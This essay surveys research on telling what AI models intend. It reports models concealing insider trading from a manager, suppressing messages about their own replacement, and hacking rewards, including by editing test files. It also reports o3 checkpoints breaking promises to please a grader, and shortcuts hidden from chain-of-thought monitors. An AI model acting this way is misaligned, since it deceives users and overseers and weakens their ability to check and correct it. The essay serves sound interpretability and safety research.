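**Utility misattribution** means assuming that a model prefers a false answer because it will mislead someone, when the model may, for example, simply be wrong. To test whether a model means to mislead, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known experiment in which the model plays a trading program called Alpha. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares, and its manager, Amy, later asks whether it had inside information. If the model denies this in order to mislead Amy, it should be less likely to deny it when she already knows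 about the tip.

The models behaved this way. When Amy didn't know, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording. When answering "yes" meant admitting the tip, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but when "no" meant admitting it, the differences were 8 points and 1 point. Still, this is evidence that what the listener knows can affect whether a model prefers to conceal something.

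It was harder to show what goal the concealment served. Some versions of the prompt told Alpha to maximize returns. A model pursuing that goal should conceal more when concealment protects its gains and less when it forfeits them. With the first kind of question, the instruction increased concealment in both situations, by 12 and 3 points in Gemma and by 9 and 4 in Qwen. The models may have been imitating a greedy trader without pursuing profit. But checks showed they didn't reliably understand which answer would cost money, so they may instead have been pursuing profit with mistaken beliefs. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

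**Emergence misattribution** means assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. Someone who reads a misleading script aloud may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. When Shkolnikov gave the models a reason to conceal the tip and also told them how, their preference for concealment was higher than with the reason alone, by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A model that deceives someone without such prompting may still have learned the strategy from its training text. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment has shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself.

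This last standard seems too strict for deciding whether a model intended to deceive someone. People also get goals and methods from upbringing, employers and films, and a fraudster who copied a trick from a film still intended to commit fraud. The source of a strategy matters for other decisions, such as whether developers should change the prompt or the training. But whether a model is currently pursuing a goal depends on how its choices respond to changes in its situation, wherever the goal came from.

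### Is it enough that an attribution predicts behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire avoids some of these difficulties. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires. In his view, if the predictions succeed, the system has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, whatever its internal structure. Some philosophers disagree and say that a real belief requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes.

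Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's view, even though they are pessimistic about labelling deception. They point out that people already take the intentional stance towards models and get good results from doing so. A programmer might say that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one package manager when it uses another. The programmer adds a line to the prompt, and the problem goes away. A chess program can also often use a certain kind of attack without containing any representation of it, and an opponent would do well to expect that attack.

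The coin-tossing program is an easy case for the stance. If the program wanted to mislead its user, we would expect it to deny every trade it makes, but it admits half of them. Attributing a wish to deceive to the program doesn't improve our predictions, so we have no reason to do so.

It can also explain why some questions about belief have no exact answer. A person who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, if two descriptions of a model's goal make the same predictions in every possible situation, we may not need to decide between them.

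But the descriptions we care about usually agree only in the situations we have already seen. The two programs that retried a failed login, one with the goal of producing successes and the other failures, behaved identically until the server improved. Dennett's approach justifies attributing a goal to either program only if the goal predicts what the program will do after such a change. This seems like the right standard for most practical purposes, but meeting it takes new experiments, and the results can be hard to interpret if we don't know the model's beliefs.

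### An agent with a blurry map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to take beliefs into account. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a written map of a grid with walls and asked it to move one step at a time to a goal square. Most of its moves were the best available, although it did worse when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. So assuming it was trying to reach the goal square predicted its behaviour well.

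The assumption worked less well when the grid contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it fetched it and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest the model had learned from text about games that keys usually mean progress. An observer could call this a second goal or a habit, and would need to test the model with other objects to see which description predicts more of its behaviour.

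Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, with about 70% of squares correct, but they usually showed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's apparent failures to pursue its goal may therefore have resulted from mistaken beliefs about the grid.

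The figure probably overstates how much the beliefs explain. Several directions can be equally good on an open grid, so even a random wrong move would sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map. The figure was 88.4% on the most open grids where the model made mistakes and 37.4% on those with the most walls. The researchers also couldn't change the model's moves by altering its activations in a single layer, so it is unclear whether the model used the map that the probes found.

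### Which features of a situation matter

The same problem arises when researchers study misbehaviour. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found one of the many prompts that can make a model do almost anything. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such explanations by testing models on many random combinations of situational features and estimating each feature's effect on their behaviour.

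The researchers studied 23 models in 11 scenarios, in each of which the model could act against what the people involved wanted. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied six strategic features, which ought to matter to an agent pursuing a goal of its own. These included a conflict between the model's goals and people's goals, a threat to replace the model, and whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. They also varied six other features, such as instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant text and the date.

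Across more than 600,000 trials, the two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. More capable models were no more strategic overall, although there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to goal conflicts. When stating a goal or introducing a conflict had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour 92% of the time.

Whether the misbehaviour would work had little effect on how often the models chose it, which is some evidence that they weren't choosing it for its consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that this feature was often less obvious than the threats and conflicts, and they don't know whether the models noticed it. A model that cared about consequences but missed the relevant sentence would have behaved the same way.

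Even a large effect can have an innocent explanation. In one scenario, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a decision about buying computer chips. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one. They may have been putting their own goals first. However, in the transcripts they often asked the user for clarification instead, which could be a sensible response to a more serious disagreement.

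Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, these three were also the most likely to mention that they might be in a test. The researchers had also adjusted the scenarios to produce more misbehaviour, because their first versions typically produced none. The results are therefore better evidence of what affects these models in tests than of how they behave in ordinary use.

### Reading the model's reasoning

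Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would escape notice and that developers could easily make the chain of thought less informative.

An explicit plan is strong evidence of intent. If a model writes that it will hide a trade from its manager and then does so, there is usually little doubt that the behavior should be labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues add that the models of 2025 had trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, and that the most sophisticated known cases of deception all involved written reasoning. The known cases follow this pattern partly because researchers have trouble recognizing deception that leaves no written trace. A detector tested only on written plans might recognize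 just the language of plotting and miss a model that plots silently.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the model's answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that the chains of thought of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not always faithful. So finding no suspicious plan in a chain of thought is much weaker evidence about the model's intent than finding one.

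Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

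| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Shortcuts taken without mentioning them | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as their signs did, it would have taken 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. The penalty would have made silent shortcuts about four times as common without reducing the total.

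In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one small experiment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

Training made penalized words less likely and continued to reward the shortcuts. This could produce a habit of not mentioning the shortcuts, much like the harsher loan summaries, without the model deciding to hide anything. Concluding that the model hid them deliberately would be another claim about intent, which needs its own evidence.

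Future models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

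Developers therefore combine a model's reasoning with other evidence. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic explains how its researchers judge whether a model failed to notice a harm or noticed it and went ahead. They look at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done and how its behaviour changed in similar situations. They also read its reasoning, but treat it cautiously.

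### Asking the model afterwards

Suppose a model has written the login function with its 37-second wait, and we ask why it chose that number. It might answer that the partner's lock lasts 36 seconds and that it added one second to be safe. This may be true, but the conversation contains both the note about the lock and the finished code, so a different model reading it for the first time could give the same answer. The explanation therefore doesn't establish that the lock is why the model wrote 37, even though it shows that the lock is a good reason for a 37-second wait.

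Shkolnikov found that language models could come up with reasons for a choice after it was made. When software picked an option at random and added it to the conversation, the models gave reasons for having chosen it. When the prompt had already supplied both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason. A later explanation can therefore be accurate, but it can sound equally sensible when there was no earlier reason to report.

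Asking a programmer years later has some of the same problems. The programmer may have forgotten the reason, or may reread the code, remember that the partner used to lock accounts, and sincerely offer an explanation that has only just occurred to them. They may also prefer to say they planned for the lock rather than admit they guessed. But the programmer made the choice and may remember something about it, such as an argument about the lock or an afternoon spent watching connections drop. They can also look for an old email that might prove them wrong.

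A model usually has no memory of a past conversation apart from its text. If the text includes a chain of thought written before the model made a choice, that is more like a programmer's notes from the time than a recollection, and it is better evidence than anything the model says afterwards. If the reason never appeared in the text, asking the model about it later may only produce a new guess.

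With a model, though, researchers don't have to rely on its explanation. They can rerun the conversation hundreds of times with a different lock, or train copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, and see what changes.

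## Which experiments separate motives that produce the same behaviour?

Rerunning a conversation with a 60-second lock would show whether a model bases the login wait on the lock. It wouldn't show whether the model's motive is to make the logins work or to get a high score from its grader, because a wait of 61 seconds serves both. An action is evidence for one motive over another only if it is more likely under the first motive than under the second. So researchers have to find or create a situation where the motives would lead to different actions, such as the faulty test with a ten-second limit.

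### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent trying to get the coin would have behaved the same way as one trying to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agents tended to miss it and run on to the end of the level.

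Counting coins alone would have made this hard to see. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with similar training got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that cycled randomly between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident. Their agent got the coin more often than that, so it may also have had some tendency to seek it.

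Moving the coin separates only the goals the researchers had in mind. The end wall is always on the right, so an agent that wants to go right and one that wants to reach the end wall would still behave the same way. We also have to assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants, since a planner that chose the worst actions for its reward could produce the same runs.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found a remedy. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. An agent that only runs right misses some of those coins and loses reward, so training discourages that behaviour.

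### Why more varied training may not be enough

The same remedy may fail for a model that seeks reward. Developers can move the coin away from the wall, but they can't train a model on examples where doing what the grader rewards earns a low reward. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will score well on every example.

Looking for cheating doesn't show whether a model is seeking reward either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score. A program that steers a boat in a racing game hacked its reward by learning to spin in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of a grader. A language model would be seeking reward without hacking it if it noticed that it could pass a set of tests by writing in the expected answers, but solved the problem properly because it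 suspected a grader would catch the shortcut.

Researchers can write a prompt that creates a conflict between the user and the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A user asked for an odd number, while accompanying data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

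However, models can recognize such a conflict as a test. One model in the study chose the user's preference, which looked loyal to the user, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice. Models may also disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular punctuation style in code. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed before giving them any task.

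### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, that all treat some false claim as true. The model under study is then trained to predict this text, as in pre-training. In this experiment, the documents described what various parties prefer but never how AI models respond, because a model trained on descriptions of the behaviour might copy it without caring about anyone's preferences.

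The claims were mostly about small matters of style in Python. For example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension, or with a loop that adds one item at a time:

```python
waits = [2 * d for d in delays]

waits = []
for d in delays:
    waits.append(2 * d)
```

Both versions produce the same list. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors and code that stops when one occurs. Neither option in any pair is generally correct, so a preference for one is easier to trace to a belief about what somebody wants.

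If a model learned only that its grader rewards comprehensions and then wrote more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and they saw it in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. In those trials, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

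To prevent this, the researchers trained two copies of each model on documents about two parties who disagree. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. In idealized cases it would work like this:

| What the model does | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
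|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both and usually writes comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

A habit that has nothing to do with either party cancels out. For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentage points. A rate already near 0% or 100% can't move many points closer to that limit, however strongly the model responds. Going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5.

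They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". The law was a control, because it should have little influence on a coding model's behaviour.

### Checking the method on models with known goals

Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on three model organisms. They had trained each one from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to please a different party: the grader, users or the leadership. They put the original model in a workspace where the three parties' wishes conflicted, told it which party to serve, and kept the attempts that ended in the right action. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared as its own goal, and trained on the result.

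On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for every organism. When it compared the grader with users, for example, the organism that was supposed to please the grader had an 81-point gap in the grader's favour. The researchers repeated the check on three more sets of coding tasks, and the results were right except for the organism that was supposed to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on all three.

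The researchers attribute this to the organism, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this organism had learned its new goal less thoroughly than the other two. The explanation is plausible, and the organism did favour users more than the original model. But someone testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether such a result came from the model or the method, so the measure seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying a single version's strongest motive.

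### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment compared four checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. OpenAI provided them from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement.

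They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, scoring only the style of the code. Some were ordinary programming exercises, while ten set the coding in a morally loaded situation, such as deciding whether to falsify a compliance report. Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late one, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and the leadership, hardly changed.

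That contrast suggests that the late checkpoint's ability to learn from documents or remember them doesn't fully explain the increase, because we would expect an improvement in either to widen the other gaps too. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two, so it doesn't apply equally to all coding work.

Siding with a grader about quotation marks is fairly harmless, and a user might even want code that passes an automatic style check. The researchers therefore also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

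| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the first condition, and the late checkpoint's were about 68 times as high. The 9% doesn't mean the late checkpoint had become honest, since in that condition it was acting against what it believed its developers wanted. The same pattern appeared in a separate test where the model could falsify a log.

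In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, and that these would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise and used the tool. This reasoning supports the interpretation, but the gap between the copies would be evidence even without any written reasoning.

### A model trained to cheat

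Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the files that contained them. This let Højmark and colleagues run a check on models they hadn't trained.

On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference about comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This difference fits Redwood's earlier impression that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

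The documents never mentioned editing test files. If the cheating models had learned only that trick, they would not have responded more to a grader's preferences about how lists are written. So training on one kind of cheating probably made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general, at least on coding tasks.

### What the gap leaves open

Even the copies that believed the grader rewards finishing didn't break more promises than before. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. The difference between the copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

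The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might want approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed by training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both motives predict the same gap whenever a grader has power over the model. They should predict different behaviour if the model believes that its scores will no longer affect anything, because a model that sought approval only to avoid being changed would then have no reason to seek it. Testing this would require another pair of beliefs, one that the scores still have consequences and one that they don't.

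Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of inputs. A model might reason about graders when it sees a programming task with tests, but never in ordinary conversation. Their results come mostly from short coding problems and one training run, and don't show what the same model would do in a project lasting weeks. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unmeasured ways.

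Finding no gap is harder to interpret than finding one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and the models didn't always recall the new beliefs while working. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the method may have needed more adjustment for a different model. Either way, we can't assume that every reinforcement learning run produces the effect seen in o3.

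### Training history as evidence

Programmers who can't tell from the code why someone wrote it often look through the commit history. The closest equivalent for a model is a record of its training, which shows what it was rewarded for. But *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) explains that a reward strengthens both the rewarded behaviour and whatever motive led to it. If a model was rewarded for correct login code, the record doesn't show whether the reward strengthened a wish to help the user or a wish to please the grader.

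The record can still show which motives had an advantage. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait can spread during training even though the reward never refers to it. They use the Price equation, which biologists developed for natural selection:

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*].

Here *s* is how much of the trait an output has, and *T* is the model's average *s*. The number ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term covers traits that researchers measure inside the network, where the score for the same output can change. This term is zero for traits visible in the text.

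Suppose a model has 100 equally likely outputs, half of them correct, and the trait is a polite closing remark. The remark appears in 30 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, so *T* is 40%. If a training step multiplies the probability of each correct output by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8, *T* rises to (30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.8)/100, or 44%. The remark becomes more common because it appeared more often in correct outputs than in wrong ones. If it had been equally common in both, *T* would have stayed at 40%.

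Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation tracked this change closely, but it follows from the definition of ω, so it would hold for any training step. To predict a change, researchers also need to know which outputs the training will make more likely.

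*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

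This could happen because a habit that helps with only one kind of task gets less practice as the number of kinds grows. If training is limited to 1,000 steps, such a habit gets about 500 steps of practice with two kinds of task, but only about 10 with 100 kinds. A strategy that helps with every task gets 1,000 steps in both cases, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, which models the same process with simplified equations, adds that some motives may improve faster than others. A model that thinks explicitly about reward might find successful strategies sooner, even if it starts out bad at getting reward.

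Adding variety to the training tasks removes motives that fail on some of them and favours those that succeed on all of them. In the coin experiment, variety fixed the problem because running right stopped working once the coins moved. But seeking reward works on any task that offers a reward, so variety favours it.

Doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so the prediction doesn't distinguish it from reward-seeking. As with the faulty test, reward-seeking gets more reward than following the developers' intent only when graders make mistakes, so a record of how often the graders were wrong would help an observer judge between the two motives.

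Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training favours about equally, and expresses doubt that it is especially likely. For example, a model that wants to keep its current goals through training has the same reason to score well as one that simply likes high scores. According to the essay, it is also far from certain that any of these motives will arise, partly because developers can use techniques that help well-intentioned models score nearly as highly.

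When several motives earn the same reward, the outcome may depend on how the model behaved before reinforcement learning began. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a simulated model can complete a task in two equally rewarded ways, and training can strengthen whichever one the model already used more often. To explain the result, an observer would therefore need to know the model's starting habits as well as all the rewards.

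Researchers can get some of this information by running the same experiment on each saved checkpoint. With o3, this showed that sensitivity to the grader grew during reinforcement learning. More closely spaced checkpoints might show which tasks the model was training on when its sensitivity grew fastest. Developers could then check whether the graders for those tasks had been rewarding the wrong things.

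## Can looking inside a model show what it intended?

Besides comparing how saved versions of a model behave, researchers can examine one model's activations as it works, which sometimes distinguishes between explanations that fit the same outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It might have overlooked the tool's result, trusted its own arithmetic, or deliberately hidden the discrepancy.

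The activations suggested that the model had worked out its own answer before using the tool, and relied on that answer more than on the tool's result. Signs that it had detected a problem appeared only as it wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that it had detected the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

That conclusion required a lot of interpretation. A network's internals are like code without comments or variable names, because each token produces thousands of numbers and nobody has recorded what any of them stands for. A researcher who decides that a pattern means "hiding something" is matching a human concept to a set of operations, as a programmer does when deciding that some code reserves an airline seat, and either of them can be wrong.

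### Probes

A probe learns to detect a property from labelled examples, so its results depend on how carefully the researcher chose them. For *They Infer What You Meant*, published in July 2026, Kwon wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The recognition and criticism versions end with the same words and differ only in the opening, which shows either that the sender is proud of the work or that they would rather hear about the flaws now.

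Kwon recorded each model's activations just before it replied and trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. To stop the probe from learning the words of the openings, Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that used only the words was right 48% of the time, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24.

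The probe scored 100% at every layer in a deliberately flawed version of the test that didn't hold back any phrasings from training. This looks more impressive than the result of the proper test, but it could have come entirely from the wording.

The probes also worked when the sender never stated a preference. A present for the sender's mother implies a wish for appreciation, while a piece for a portfolio implies a wish for scrutiny. Across six models, probes identified the implied intent 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the words alone. This evidence is weaker because messages about presents are also warmer. When Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%.

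*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that two prompts containing a loop also differ in their variable names, length and nesting, all of which affect the activations. If a researcher writes a few similar prompts by hand, the result may hold only for prompts like those. Sampling real code instead holds nothing fixed, so the pattern may reflect something that tends to occur near loops rather than the loops themselves.

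Kwon could confidently label the examples, having written the messages and decided what each sender wanted. Researchers can't label a model's own intent this way, an obstacle Smith and colleagues also found when they tried to test deception detectors.

### Representing an intent without acting on it

A probe can find a goal in a model's activations even if the model isn't pursuing it. In all six of Kwon's models, a probe could read a stated intent perfectly, but three of the models often offered feedback to people who wanted only recognition. The table shows how often each model's replies respected that wish, first without steering and then with it. Steering means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations as the model writes.

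| Model | Normal | Steered towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

So when a model ignores what a user wants, we can't conclude that it failed to work that out. We also can't conclude that a model has a goal just because its activations represent that goal. In this experiment, the intent was the sender's. A model that reads a story about a thief probably represents the thief's plan too, and a probe for theft might respond to it, even though the model isn't planning to steal anything.

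Steering can provide the causal evidence that a probe lacks. Kwon tried 48 random patterns of the same strength on each of two Qwen models, and none changed the replies as much as the pattern based on the senders' intent. Kwon had to search for a layer where steering worked, but for two models the effect also held on messages not used in the search.

However, steering often changes more than the researcher wants. When Kwon applied the same pattern to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies containing feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. The pattern may have made the models treat every sender as wanting recognition, or it may simply have suppressed feedback. Kwon favours the first explanation because a separate pattern that tracked feedback pointed in a very different direction from this one. That is reasonable evidence, though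 Kwon could only roughly estimate the feedback pattern.

Steering can also fail even when a probe works fairly well. Probes correctly identified whether senders wanted support or practical help 71% to 86% of the time, but steering with the pattern they detected worked no better than steering with random patterns. As with variable roles, the model may still use the information, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or pattern.

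### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the steering experiments on variable roles, can find properties that nobody has named yet. It learns to rebuild each activation from a set of features, and its training penalizes using too many of them at once. A common version minimizes

‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|.

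Here *h* is the activation, *d*ᵢ is the pattern of numbers belonging to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is. The first term penalizes inaccurate copies, the second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them. Splitting an activation into a few features can separate these overlapping concepts.

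*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training doesn't reward features for being understandable. A person or a language model has to name each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. A name can be wrong even if it predicts when the feature will be active. For example, a feature that responds to our login function might represent locked accounts, waiting, or errors in general, which often occur together.

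Researchers can test a feature's label by intervening on the feature. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the label, because the replacement could easily have failed to produce that answer. But explaining this one short answer took a great deal of human work, and a production model has millions of features.

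### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes the outputs of earlier tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret. Its new method, the natural language autoencoder, uses ordinary English in place of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. The two train together, and the verbalizer earns more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

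Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Descriptions can score well without being true or readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, then penalized it for drifting too far from what it had learned.

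The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

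Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, much as a library shelf mark leads a librarian to the right book without describing its contents. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this in October on one publicly released autoencoder, using the reconstructor to compare descriptions. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when Denamganaï made one claim in a description false, the original scored higher than the altered version only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

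The false claims in this test were about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Claims about a model's plans may be harder to check. In practice, auditors would also compare many descriptions and look for repeated themes, so the result is mainly a reason not to trust individual sentences.

More training may not rid the descriptions of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour as training continued, but also included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one. It was about as useful as the standard method, and unsupported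 details increased more slowly.

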